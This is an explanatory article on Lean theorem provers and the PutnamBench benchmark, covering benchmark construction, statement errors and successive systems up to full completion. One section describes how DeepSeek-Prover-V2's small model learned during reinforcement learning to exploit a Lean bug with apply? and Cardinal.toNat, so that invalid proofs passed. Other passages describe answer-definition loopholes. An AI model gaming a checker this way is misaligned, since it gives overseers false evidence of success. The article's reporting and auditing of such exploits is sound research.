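# Formal theorem provers on PutnamBench, 2024–2025: DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover, Seed-Prover and others

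## What does PutnamBench ask a prover to do, and what counts as a solve?

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, rewritten in formal languages so that a computer can check a proof of each one. Researchers use it to test automated theorem provers, AI systems that try to write a proof of a given mathematical statement. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *PutnamBench* in July 2024 and reported that the systems they tried could prove only one of its 640 problems in Lean, the language used by DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover, Seed-Prover and most of their rivals. By August 2026 provers had solved the entire set, which had grown to 672 problems.

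The Putnam, run every year by the Mathematical Association of America, is the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Thousands of students in the United States and Canada take two three-hour sessions, each with six problems in roughly increasing order of difficulty. Problems are named by year, session and position, so 1988 B1 is the first problem of the second session in 1988. The maximum score is 120 points, and UT Austin's *PutnamBench* web page gives the typical median as zero. Students must write a proof for every problem, including those that also ask for a number or a set.

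PutnamBench replaces the human grader with Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant in which theorems and proofs are both code. Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved results. During a proof, Lean keeps a list of open goals, and each step (a "tactic") changes or closes one of them. The word `sorry` can stand in for any missing piece so that the rest of the file still compiles. The kernel, a small core of Lean, checks the finished proof against the system's logical rules and determines whether it is accepted. Each benchmark problem is a theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be, and the prover must replace `sorry` with a proof.

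### The one problem solved at release

Putnam 1988 B1 asks for a proof that every composite number ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive integers. Here are the Lean statement and GPT-4's proof, with comments added after the dashes:

```lean
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
  ∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,        -- for all integers a and b of at least 2
  ∃ x y z : ℤ,             -- there exist integers x, y and z,
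  x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧  -- all of them positive, such that
  a * b = x * y + x * z    -- ab equals these two products,
    + y * z + 1 := by      -- plus a third, plus 1; the proof follows
  intro a ha b hb          -- take any such a and b
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1      -- choose x, y and z
  constructor
  linarith                 -- x is positive
  constructor
  linarith                 -- y is positive
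  constructor
  linarith                 -- z is positive
  ring                     -- and the equation holds
```

The only step that takes insight is the line that begins with `use`, where the prover picks x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. After that, `constructor` splits off one condition at a time, `linarith` proves the simple inequalities, and `ring` confirms by routine algebra that (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 equals ab. COPRA, a program that asks GPT-4 for one step at a time and can back up after a bad one, had trouble with the same choice when it tried the problem in Coq, another proof language. It first guessed 1, 1 and ab − 1, which makes the right-hand side 2ab, and had to back up before it found values that work.

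Tsoukalas and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of the 640 Lean problems, and it solved only 1988 B1. COPRA, with one search of up to 60 queries per problem, solved only the same one. ReProver, a smaller model trained to look up useful Mathlib results as it works, solved none. GPT-4o struggled partly because it kept using the syntax of Lean 3, an older and incompatible version. But the problem it did solve is among the easiest ever to appear on the Putnam, according to the project page.

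A file can compile without counting as a solve, because it may contain a `sorry`, assume an extra axiom, or prove a statement that the prover has altered. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses SafeVerify to guard against this. SafeVerify compares the submitted theorem with the original, permits only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the proof through the kernel. Such checks matter because a Lean bug, since fixed, let two invalid proofs into DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed PutnamBench solutions, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026).

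### Building the set, and why its size varies

Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the formal statements by hand over several months. Each problem took about 25 minutes per language, and a second person then spent about ten minutes checking it. They started with Lean, then formalized all 640 problems in Isabelle and 412 in Coq.

Algebra accounts for 253 problems, analysis for 226, number theory for 107, geometry for 68, linear algebra for 51, abstract algebra for 28, combinatorics for 26, probability for nine and set theory for eight. The counts add up to more than 640 because a problem can have several labels. Geometry and probability problems are less common than in the real contest because of gaps in the libraries. Lean had too little Euclidean geometry for most of the contest's geometry problems, and even a simple probability question can require a lot of formal theory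 to state. The same gaps make some of the included problems awkward. Tsoukalas (2024), in *PutnamBench*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, invited other users to look for mistakes, and the first problem that Eric Wieser opened exposed a gap in Mathlib, which had no result giving the area of a triangle. A prover attempting that problem would have to build the missing theory first, which contestants don't have to do.

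The original problems came from exams since 1962, and the set has kept growing. By March 2025 the Lean total had risen by 17 to 657. At most twelve of those additions could have come from the 2024 exam, so contributors had also added older problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), the company's results page for its prover Aleph, still listed 660 problems on 30 November 2025 and listed 672 in its next update, in December. The increase matches the twelve problems on that month's exam, which are now in the benchmark.

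Teams often keep using the copy they downloaded, which is why papers also report scores out of 644 or 658. In *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) list Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 of 644 next to Seed-Prover 1.5's 580 of 660 in a table of earlier results, and warn that the comparison is not controlled. The denominator makes little difference, since 86 is 13.4% of 644 and 12.8% of 672. Changes in the wording of individual problems can matter more.

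### What pass@k measures

GPT-4's ten attempts per problem make its result a "pass@10" score. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of a solve is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a prover gets a problem right once in a thousand tries, it has about a 3% chance of solving it within 32 attempts and about a 64% chance within 1,024. On a hundred such problems, the same model would therefore score about 3 in a paper that used the lower limit and about 64 in one that used the higher limit. More attempts don't help on a problem the model has no chance of solving. Otherwise, repeated attempts are unusually useful in formal mathematics, because Lean can pick one valid proof out of a thousand failures without anyone reading them.

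In the forum thread, Jason Rute, who had worked on a prover for Coq, reported that the share of theorems solved tends to rise with the logarithm of the time spent, and said he wished more papers plotted the whole curve. Will Sawin replied that this rise must eventually stop because a prover cannot solve more than 100% of the problems, and that one system's curve may cross another's when both are given more time. Comparing two systems using the same amount of compute avoids this difficulty, but few papers do it.

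Systems also differ in what they count as one attempt. COPRA's single attempt could include 60 queries to GPT-4. Moalla and colleagues note that two later systems, Goedel-Architect and AxProverBase, both report pass@1, though Goedel-Architect may revise its proof plan up to 16 times within one attempt and AxProverBase may go through 50 rounds of work. Their pass@1 scores are not very comparable to those of a prover that writes one proof without revising it.

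### Who finds the answer?

Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For example, Putnam 2008 B5 asks for all continuously differentiable functions f on the real numbers such that, for every rational q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. (The answer is x + n and −x + n, for every integer n.) A question like this becomes a theorem only when someone supplies the answer. Earlier benchmarks included the answer in the statement, which can remove most of the difficulty.

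Tsoukalas and colleagues instead put the answer in a separate definition, so that a team can have its prover either find the answer and prove it correct, or receive the correct answer and supply only the proof. They used the second, easier task for their own baselines. Tsoukalas confirmed on the forum that his team had inserted the true answers before running any system. UT Austin's project page describes both tasks but does not specify which one a leaderboard entry must perform, so anyone comparing two scores has to check which task each paper used.

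Making the harder task compulsory would require a rule for what counts as an answer, and Lean has no such rule. When a problem asks whether a claim is true or false, the natural formalization leaves a blank called `solution` and asks for a proof that the claim holds exactly when `solution` does. Adam Topaz pointed out on the forum that a prover could fill the blank with the claim itself. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. A prover that defines `solution` as the Riemann hypothesis can easily prove in Lean that the hypothesis holds if and only if `solution` does.

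Requiring a true-or-false data type does not close the loophole, because Lean's classical logic can turn any proposition into a value of that type. Mario Carneiro replied that the blank must literally contain "True" or "False", in which case a proof really would win the million dollars. Lean's kernel does not check how the answer is written, so enforcing this rule requires a separate program that inspects the expression.

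Such a program is feasible for true-or-false questions. It is harder to write for "find all functions" problems, where "the set of all functions with the required property" is a correct but useless answer. Tsoukalas acknowledged that his team had not tried to define in general what form an answer should take. Moalla and colleagues later found the same loophole in a different benchmark and did not count proofs that used it.

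### When the formal statement is wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), by Moritz Firsching and colleagues, uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. A misformalization can turn a problem into a different one, whereas supplying the answer only makes it easier. The kernel cannot detect this error, because it checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written.

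Errors in a formal statement can make a problem easier or harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five other Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including false theorems and theorems with contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions make a problem trivial because anything follows from them. If the translator drops a necessary condition, the theorem may be false, and no prover can solve it as written. Lean's conventions can also cause errors. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The auditors tested provers on corrected statements and found that such defects had raised some scores and lowered others.

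PutnamBench has had errors of this kind from the start. Twenty-three minutes after the announcement, David Renshaw noticed that the formal statement of 2008 B5, which the paper used as an example, gave its key condition only as a default value. A default is not a restriction in Lean, so the theorem still had to hold for any other condition substituted for it, and it does not. The published paper has a corrected version. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported machine-checked refutations of two statements in the copy they ran, and listed them separately from the problems their system had proved. One was 2017 B3, which should conclude that f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version had `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2.

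Putnam 2013 A5 took much longer to fix. The problem is to show that if a list of weights gives a nonnegative weighted sum of triangle areas for every choice of points in the plane, it also does so for every choice of points in space. In July 2024 Wieser pointed out that the Lean version measured each triangle in space by its volume, which is zero. Every sum in space was therefore zero, which made the conclusion trivially true.

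The obvious repair, using a two-dimensional measure, would also fail, as Joseph Myers explained in August. For triples of real numbers, Mathlib's default distance is the largest difference between coordinates, not the Euclidean distance, so the "area" of a triangle would depend on how it tilts. In March 2025, Myers thought the benchmark still had this fault.

The maintainers corrected the statement of 2013 A5, apparently in the summer of 2026, after several systems had attempted the full set. Before the correction, Moalla and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the version of 23 July, and 2013 A5 was one of two problems it failed to solve. On the version of 26 August, seven of eight new runs with the same model proved the corrected statement, which suggests that the wording had been the main obstacle.

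Provers have found many of the other errors. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports corrections to 28 problems, about 4% of the set. Logical Intelligence made 15 of them during its December 2025 run and another 12 in the next run. Aleph had both the English problem and the Lean version, and proposed a change when the two did not match. Employees checked each proposal by hand, and the maintainers accepted all 28 into the official dataset. This arrangement is slightly uncomfortable because a competitor was rewriting questions that it then answered, so the maintainers' review matters a good deal. But without the corrections, the benchmark would have kept statements that nobody could prove. Logical Intelligence says that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of them.

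Many mistakes survived a second person's check. Myers's explanation is that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement until someone has written a formal proof of it, because writing the proof exposes wrong definitions. The PutnamBench team had written no such proofs, which left the statements less thoroughly checked. It also planned not to publish any, so that they could not leak into the training data of the models under test.

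If maintainers correct a benchmark while people are using it, an old score may no longer describe the current problems. Wieser, who contributed fixes, argued for making corrections anyway. He noted that updating Lean and Mathlib also changes how hard a problem is, and that freezing everything on an old version would reward models that excel at the benchmark but are much less useful to people working with current Lean. Faulty statements also make comparisons with human contestants unreliable, because the contestants almost always get the correct question, which is usually harder. Myers added that a newer Mathlib has more definitions, which lets the maintainers state problems they previously had to leave out.

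How much the errors distort a score depends on how many problems have been solved. In March 2025 the best entry on the leaderboard had solved eight problems, so one or two accidentally trivial statements could have changed the ranking. By January 2026 Aleph had solved all but four, and a single unprovable statement is enough to prevent a perfect score.

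## How did DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover raise the count from 1 to 86?

Self-play Theorem Prover, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, set the early-2025 record by solving eight problems with 3,200 attempts per problem. The first version of Goedel-Prover solved seven with 512. General-purpose language models given one attempt per problem solved between zero and three of 657. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026), such models then had only a limited ability to write Lean, and provers often needed special training in the language. Most of the progress up to the summer of 2025 came from better training methods.

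### Training on verified proofs

The first obstacle was a shortage of training examples. Lean Workbook, a large public collection, had 140,000 formal statements but proofs for only 15,700. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate about 900,000 ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, most in two styles. Together with Lean Workbook, this provided 1.78 million statements for training.

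They then used expert iteration, which trains a model repeatedly on its own verified proofs. An existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, wrote 16 attempts at each statement, and Lean checked them. The team kept one correct proof for each solved statement and trained a new model on the collection. Each new model wrote the attempts for the next round. After eight rounds, the collection covered more than 800,000 statements. In each round, writing the proofs took six hours on 64 GPUs, and checking them took ten hours on 8,000 CPUs.

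The method depends on Lean checking proofs reliably. If a second language model graded informal proofs instead, its mistakes would enter the training data. Reinforcement learning uses Lean's result more directly, as a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for any other. Training then makes the rewarded proofs more likely.

The drawback is that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. On miniF2F, a set of 488 formal problems mostly from high-school contests, Goedel-Prover did better with 32 attempts than its predecessor did with 3,200. On PutnamBench it only matched ABEL, an earlier system that had solved seven problems with 596 attempts. (Lin and colleagues had counted an eighth solve until the benchmark's maintainers told them that the statement was wrong.)

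To keep the practice problems within the prover's reach, Dong and Ma gave their system a second role, a conjecturer, which writes new statements that are related to known ones and barely provable. This gave the prover more successes to learn from, but on PutnamBench, increasing the attempts from 128 to 3,200 raised the number of problems solved only from seven to eight.

Kimina-Prover Preview, which Project Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2025, is a newer type of prover that reasons at length in ordinary language before writing the Lean proof. To train it, the team collected complete formal proofs with their informal counterparts, had a general model reconstruct the reasoning that could connect them, and then used reinforcement learning. The version with 7 billion (7B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, solved ten PutnamBench problems at pass@192.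 On miniF2F, the 7B and 72B versions both solved about 53% of problems with a single attempt at each, but with 1,024 attempts the 72B version reached 78% and the 7B version 71%.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and subgoals

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover that solved 49 problems by the company's own count. This model also reasons before it writes a proof, but *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes producing the training examples in the opposite order, from informal plan to formal proof.

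They first asked DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to think through a theorem in English and write an outline of the proof in Lean. General models were bad at finishing Lean proofs but could state the intermediate steps. A made-up outline for a much easier theorem, that 3 divides n³ − n, could look like this:

```lean
theorem three_dvd (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h1 : n^3 - n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by sorry
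  have h2 : 3 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rw [h1]      -- replace n^3 - n by the product
  exact h2     -- which is what h2 is about
```

Each `have` line states a subgoal and leaves its proof as `sorry`. The last two lines already show that the theorem follows from the subgoals. A 7B prover then tried to prove the subgoals one at a time, and could use the earlier ones as assumptions. This kept each search small, and the 7B model needed much less compute than DeepSeek-V3 would have.

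When the 7B prover could not prove a theorem whole but had proved all of its subgoals, the team combined those proofs into a complete one and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. This gave them a few hundred examples in which an English plan leads to a verified proof. The subgoals also became practice problems for expert iteration, with difficulty between what the prover could already do and the full theorems.

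The team trained a 671B model on these examples and on the shorter proofs from expert iteration, and then applied reinforcement learning. In each step the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and the algorithm compared each proof's reward with the average for its problem. If four of the 32 proofs succeed, the average is 0.125, and training makes those four more likely and the other 28 less likely. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the problem has no effect on training. Ren and colleagues therefore chose hard problems that the model could sometimes solve. Early in training they also penalized proofs that dropped the planned subgoals, because the model's proofs often did not follow its plan.

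The finished prover does not need DeepSeek-V3. It uses whole-proof generation, writing its own plan and then the complete proof in one go. Ren and colleagues also trained a new 7B model on the large one's output, and tested both with and without the written reasoning:

| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671B, with reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |
| 671B, proof only | 9 | 11 | 16 |
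| 7B, with reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 7B, proof only | 11 | 15 | 23 |

These scores are out of 658, but the team ran only 649 problems because nine were incompatible with its version of Lean. Reasoning tripled the large model's count at 1,024 attempts. Oddly, the small model in the bottom row solved twice as many problems without reasoning as with it, and more than the large model did without reasoning. On miniF2F, as expected, the small model had done worse without reasoning and had trailed the large model.

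### Thirteen extra solves, and a fault in Lean

Ren and colleagues reported that the 7B model in proof-only mode had solved 13 problems that the 671B model had not, which would raise the combined total from 49 to 62. They presented this odd result as a discovery, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", and pointed to the 7B model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat`, a Lean function that converts cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets) into natural numbers. They included two examples, for the problems 2005 A4 and 2007 B4.

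A day after the release, Wang Jingting wrote in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) had started on the Lean community's forum, that the two examples did not seem to prove anything. Both proofs relied on `apply?`, a search tool that suggests library results while someone is writing a proof. If none of its suggestions finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap as `sorry` would.

Lean normally warns the user when this happens. In version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a failed `apply?` could suppress the warning if the proof also left a "universe level" undetermined. (Lean sorts types into levels to avoid paradoxes such as a set of all sets.) Routing the proof through `Cardinal.toNat` leaves a level undetermined in this way. Lean then printed no error, did not record the theorem and never sent the proof to the kernel. Thomas Zhu reduced the trick to two short steps that "prove" False,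 the statement that is never true, without an error or warning.

The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that reads the code and reports problems. The kernel never received these proofs, so it had not accepted anything false. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the earlier DeepSeek provers, said that the checking program for those provers relied on Lean's warnings and that the new prover's probably did too. Such a program accepts a proof if Lean reports no problems. Forum users found the fault in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected all versions before 4.20.0.

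Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run:

- Compiling the files again would not have helped, because compilation was what had gone wrong.
- Asking Lean which axioms each theorem used would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have answered that no such theorem existed.
- lean4checker, which replays recorded proofs through the kernel, would have missed it when used alone, because there was no recorded proof to replay.
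- An autograder that Rob Lewis wrote for student homework would have caught it. Both the autograder and SafeVerify reported the missing theorem when forum users tried them on one of the bad proofs.

A newer Lean would also have shown the usual warning.

Besides the two printed examples, Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirm one affected solution to a miniF2F validation problem. Zhu strongly suspected that every use of `Cardinal.toNat` by the 7B model was the same error, and *LeanTree* (2025) offers the exploit as a possible reason why the small model beat the large one on problems about cardinals. The odd row in the table fits this explanation. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7B model again and checked the axioms behind every proof that compiled. They discarded four PutnamBench "proofs" at 32 attempts per problem and eight at 128. The exploit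 was therefore common, but a new run cannot establish how many of the original 13 were false.

DeepSeek's total of 49 PutnamBench solves held up much better. In May, Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, had passed on the suspicion that the proofs were "nonsense" (InfoQ, 2025). Kevin Buzzard asked the forum how many problems DeepSeek had really solved, and Rute guessed close to 49. On 3 June, George Tsoukalas announced that he had run SafeVerify on all 49 proofs and that every one had passed. However, two of them proved faulty statements that were much easier than the real problems, an issue unrelated to `apply?`. He sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, and the leaderboard total became 47 of 657.

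DeepSeek did not answer in the thread. Xin first said that the team was on holiday, and later that it rarely discusses its work in public but was going through the results with the benchmark's maintainers. DeepSeek replied in the summer with a revised paper. According to a forum user who read it, DeepSeek acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and said that the 671B model's output showed no such behaviour. DeepSeek also removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published solutions. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu found in *ProofGate* that the remaining 438 all pass kernel-level checks.

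The same user suspected that the large model had also produced an invalid proof, because the revised paper lowered that model's miniF2F validation score by one. But DeepSeek had collected solutions to the validation problems throughout training, when a 7B prover was filling in the subgoals, so the small model may have written that proof too.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the checker rewards, so one accidental success with `apply?` is enough for the model to start learning to cheat, without anyone programming it to. Zhu first thought the combination with universe levels was a coincidence. He changed his mind when he saw that the detour through cardinals, which had no mathematical purpose, suppressed the warnings. Xin had seen no use of `apply?` in the previous model's proofs. The developer of SafeVerify concluded that laboratories should use the strictest available checker during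 training, even if it is slower. Strict checking at the end removes false solves from a score, but by then the developers may have used much of their computing budget to teach the model a useless trick.

### Goedel-Prover-V2

The second Goedel-Prover, released in July and August 2025, solved 86 problems with a 32B model, about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and took their first training proofs from both of DeepSeek's provers. They made three main changes to the usual training.

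They generated practice problems to suit the prover's current level. When it failed on a problem, a language model wrote easier variants or parts of it, and when it succeeded, the language model wrote harder ones. They also turned unfinished goals from failed Lean proofs into new problems. Some of these goals were false, so they added the negations too. This only works if the translation into Lean is reliable, and in a sample of unsolved problems from the older training set, more than 80% were mistranslated. The new translation model translated 228 of 300 test problems correctly, against 161 for Kimina's.

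The team also taught the prover to correct its own proofs. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and writes a repaired version. In reinforcement learning, half of the inputs were new theorems to prove and half were failed proofs to repair. In testing, each attempt could include two rounds of repair.

The third change, model averaging, deals with a side effect of training. Lin and colleagues saw pass@1 rise late in training while pass@32 fell, because the model's attempts were becoming too similar. Suppose a prover solves each of two problems 10% of the time. With 32 attempts it will very probably solve both. If training raises the first chance to 30% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate per attempt goes up from 10% to 15%, but the prover can now solve only one of the two problems however often it tries. To restore some variety, the team mixed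 the model's parameters before and after training:

θ_mixed = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after,

with α between 0 and 1. They did this after each main stage.

With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems (44 in the paper's introduction), compared with 22 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Adding self-correction raised its count to 57, and also increasing the attempts to 184 raised it to 86. Of the total increase of 64 over DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 35 came without more attempts and 29 came from allowing nearly six times as many. The gain of 35 reflects every difference between the two provers, including the starting model, so it does not measure the effect of the three changes alone.

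Most of the benefit of self-correction seems to come from the error messages rather than from the longer output. An attempt with self-correction can contain three proofs, but the output limit rose only from 30,000 to 40,000 tokens (word fragments), and the model solved 14 more problems. DeepSeek's model solved 11 more when it got four times as many attempts.

The `apply?` exploit could have carried over to Goedel-Prover-V2, because Lin and colleagues tested on an early build of Lean 4.9.0 and took some of their training data from the 7B DeepSeek model that used the exploit, but no case has been confirmed. Vamshi and Yang also audited the 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 and reported the exploit only for DeepSeek's model. *Prover Agent* (2025) reran the 8B version on its own setup as a precaution. Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" for miniF2F are only the problem statements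 with `sorry` in them, so outsiders cannot check the original results on that benchmark.

Goedel-Prover-V2 ranked first among open models with 86 solves, although ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached 331 at about the same time. Later experiments suggest that self-correction was the most promising of Goedel-Prover-V2's ideas. Requena and colleagues tested a newer general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Extra independent attempts helped mainly on the easier problems and almost never solved the hardest. Letting the model revise its last proof using Lean's error messages improved results more than any other component they added.

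## How did Seed-Prover and later systems solve the rest?

The provers behind the first 86 solves mostly discarded a failed proof, or repaired it once or twice before starting again. Seed-Prover, released by the Chinese company ByteDance in July 2025, could keep the parts that worked, and it solved 331 of 657 problems. Later systems built on partial progress in other ways. Many also used a lot of test-time compute, which is the computation used on a problem after training.

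### Seed-Prover's lemmas

Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, trained a model to state and prove useful lemmas, or smaller results, before it attempts the theorem. DeepSeek's subgoals were lines inside a single proof. Seed-Prover's lemmas stand outside it, so Lean can check each one separately. In this style, the proof that 3 divides n³ − n could look like this:

```lean
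lemma factored (n : ℤ) : n^3 - n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by
  ring                  -- proved
lemma product_div (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry                 -- still missing
theorem three_dvd (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  rw [factored]         -- replace n^3 - n by the product
  exact product_div n
```

The system can store `factored` and focus on `product_div`. For each hard problem, it keeps a pool of lemmas with their proofs, difficulty and dependencies, so one attempt can use lemmas proved in another.

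Like DeepSeek's provers, Seed-Prover was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs Lean accepted, but its prompts were more varied. Some included an informal proof, and others included proved lemmas or a failed attempt with Lean's error messages. This gave the model practice with the material it would have partway through a long problem. The team, which included Huajian Xin from the earlier DeepSeek provers, also built its Lean interface to guard against false proofs from commands such as `apply?`.

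Seed-Prover has three settings. In the light setting, the model revises each proof up to 8–16 times, using Lean's errors and its own summary of what it has tried. It makes 8–16 attempts of this kind, which takes one or two hours. The light setting solved 201 PutnamBench problems. The benefit of revision was clearest on a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which the light setting solved. Without revision, the model needed a budget of 8,192 attempts to solve it.

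The medium setting adds a second loop for hard lemmas. If the model states a lemma that it cannot prove, the system makes up to eight separate attempts at it, revising each up to eight times. Any lemma proved this way goes back into the main attempt. The team ran this setting on the 456 problems that the light setting had not solved. It solved 130 of them, bringing the total to 331. ByteDance later reported that this setting used 18 GPU-days per problem on Nvidia's H20 chips, equivalent to one chip running for 18 days.

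In the heavy setting, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem without committing to an approach. If the problem asks for an unknown function, for example, a conjecture might be that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove every conjecture with the light setting, and after several days it has a few thousand proved facts. It passes a few hundred of the best to the medium setting. Chen and colleagues found that lemmas with a low success rate were often crucial to the final proof. They used the heavy setting for olympiad problems but not for PutnamBench, so Seed-Prover could probably have solved more than 331 of the PutnamBench problems.

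### Hilbert and AlphaProof

By late 2025, general-purpose models were much better at proving theorems in English than in Lean. Hilbert, a system from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, takes advantage of this by pairing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2. As Requena and colleagues describe it, Hilbert first tries to prove the theorem directly. If that fails, it writes a proof sketch that Lean accepts except for the missing parts, then tries to prove each missing part separately. If a part is still too hard, Hilbert splits it in the same way.

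*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) gives an example from a high-school contest, in which 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer for some positive integer n. The first three fractions add up to 41/42, so if the whole sum is k, then 41n + 42 = 42nk. Hilbert made it a separate goal to prove that k is 1, which holds because the right-hand side would be too large if k were 2 or more. Hilbert finished the proof after one round of splitting, although DeepSeek's 671B prover had failed in more than 8,000 attempts.

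Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems (70%) with an average budget of 1,840 attempts, and 55.9% in a single run. Requena and colleagues compared the single run with their own AxProverBase, a simple loop in which Claude Opus 4.5 keeps revising its last proof. AxProverBase solved 54.7% in a single run and used about 4 million tokens per problem, against nearly 1.9 billion for Hilbert. This was an early sign that splitting problems up, as Hilbert does, might not be necessary, but the two systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Hilbert's method.

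Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is an older kind of prover that builds a proof one step at a time, searching among possible next steps. It reached silver-medal level on the 2024 IMO. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved 56.1% of PutnamBench using about 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

### Seed-Prover 1.5

ByteDance's second prover, released in December 2025, combines a better Lean prover with a workflow similar to Hilbert's. The prover is an agent, meaning that the model decides when to use its tools. It can send a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib, or run a Python program to test an idea numerically. When Lean accepts a lemma, the system saves it so the agent doesn't have to write it again. Each attempt allows up to 28 tool calls.

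The team trained the first Seed-Prover further with reinforcement learning, leaving out problems that were too easy or that it could never solve. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. On its own, the agent solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems with eight attempts at each, and it could restart each attempt from a summary several times. This beat the first Seed-Prover's medium setting, and Jiangjie Chen and colleagues say it took much less compute.

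The full workflow adds one model that writes an informal proof and another that turns it into a Lean sketch made of unproved lemmas. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but the sketch is useless if one of them is false. During training, a language model therefore also tried to prove or refute each lemma in English, which took less compute than using the Lean prover. A sketch earned a reward only if it compiled, had at least three lemmas with none judged false, and scored well for overall quality.

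The agent then tries to prove or disprove every lemma in the sketch. If it disproves one, the system has to revise the sketch. If it can do neither, the system writes an informal proof of the lemma and splits the lemma into smaller ones. This splitting can go four levels deep. If the theorem is still unproved, the system starts again with the lemmas it has already proved, and can go down another four levels.

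The workflow solved 580 of 660 problems (87.9%) with 10 H20 GPU-days per problem. The agent alone solved 221 fewer, which suggests that informal plans and repeated splitting helped a lot. But some of the gain probably came from extra compute. The team found that the number of problems solved rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, and it did not report how the agent alone would have done with the same 10 GPU-days.

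### Aleph Prover completes the set

Logical Intelligence built Aleph to prove properties of computer code. It has not published a detailed description of the system, but it has published a good deal about how much each run cost. By 30 November 2025, Aleph had solved 500 of 660 problems with a limit of $100 each. The company then reran the failures with higher limits:

- A $300 limit on the remaining 172 problems, including the 12 new ones from the 2025 contest, brought the total to 637 in December. Aleph also used more expensive models in this run.
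- A $1,000 limit on the last 35 brought it to 668 in January 2026.
- A further $500 per problem brought it to all 672 on 25 August 2026.

The average cost per solved problem rose from about $23 after the first run to $73.98 at the end, and the total was just under $50,000. The 31 problems added in January cost about $350 each, and the change in the running total implies about $1,080 for each of the last four. On average, a proof had 924 lines and 18 lemmas or theorems, and took about six hours. The longest had 7,598 lines.

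Some of the reported costs are too low. For 28 problems with faulty statements, Logical Intelligence left out what Aleph had spent before the statements were corrected. The $23 average also excluded the 160 problems that Aleph failed to solve. If Aleph spent the full $100 on each of those, the first run cost about $42 per problem. The final average includes most of this spending, because Aleph eventually solved the problems.

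By 27 August, a system called Humanfia had also reached 672. Humanfia runs an ordinary coding agent in a loop, starting a fresh session each round with the current proof and a reviewer's comments. Moalla and colleagues give its reported cost as $44.50 per problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Do provers need an elaborate workflow?

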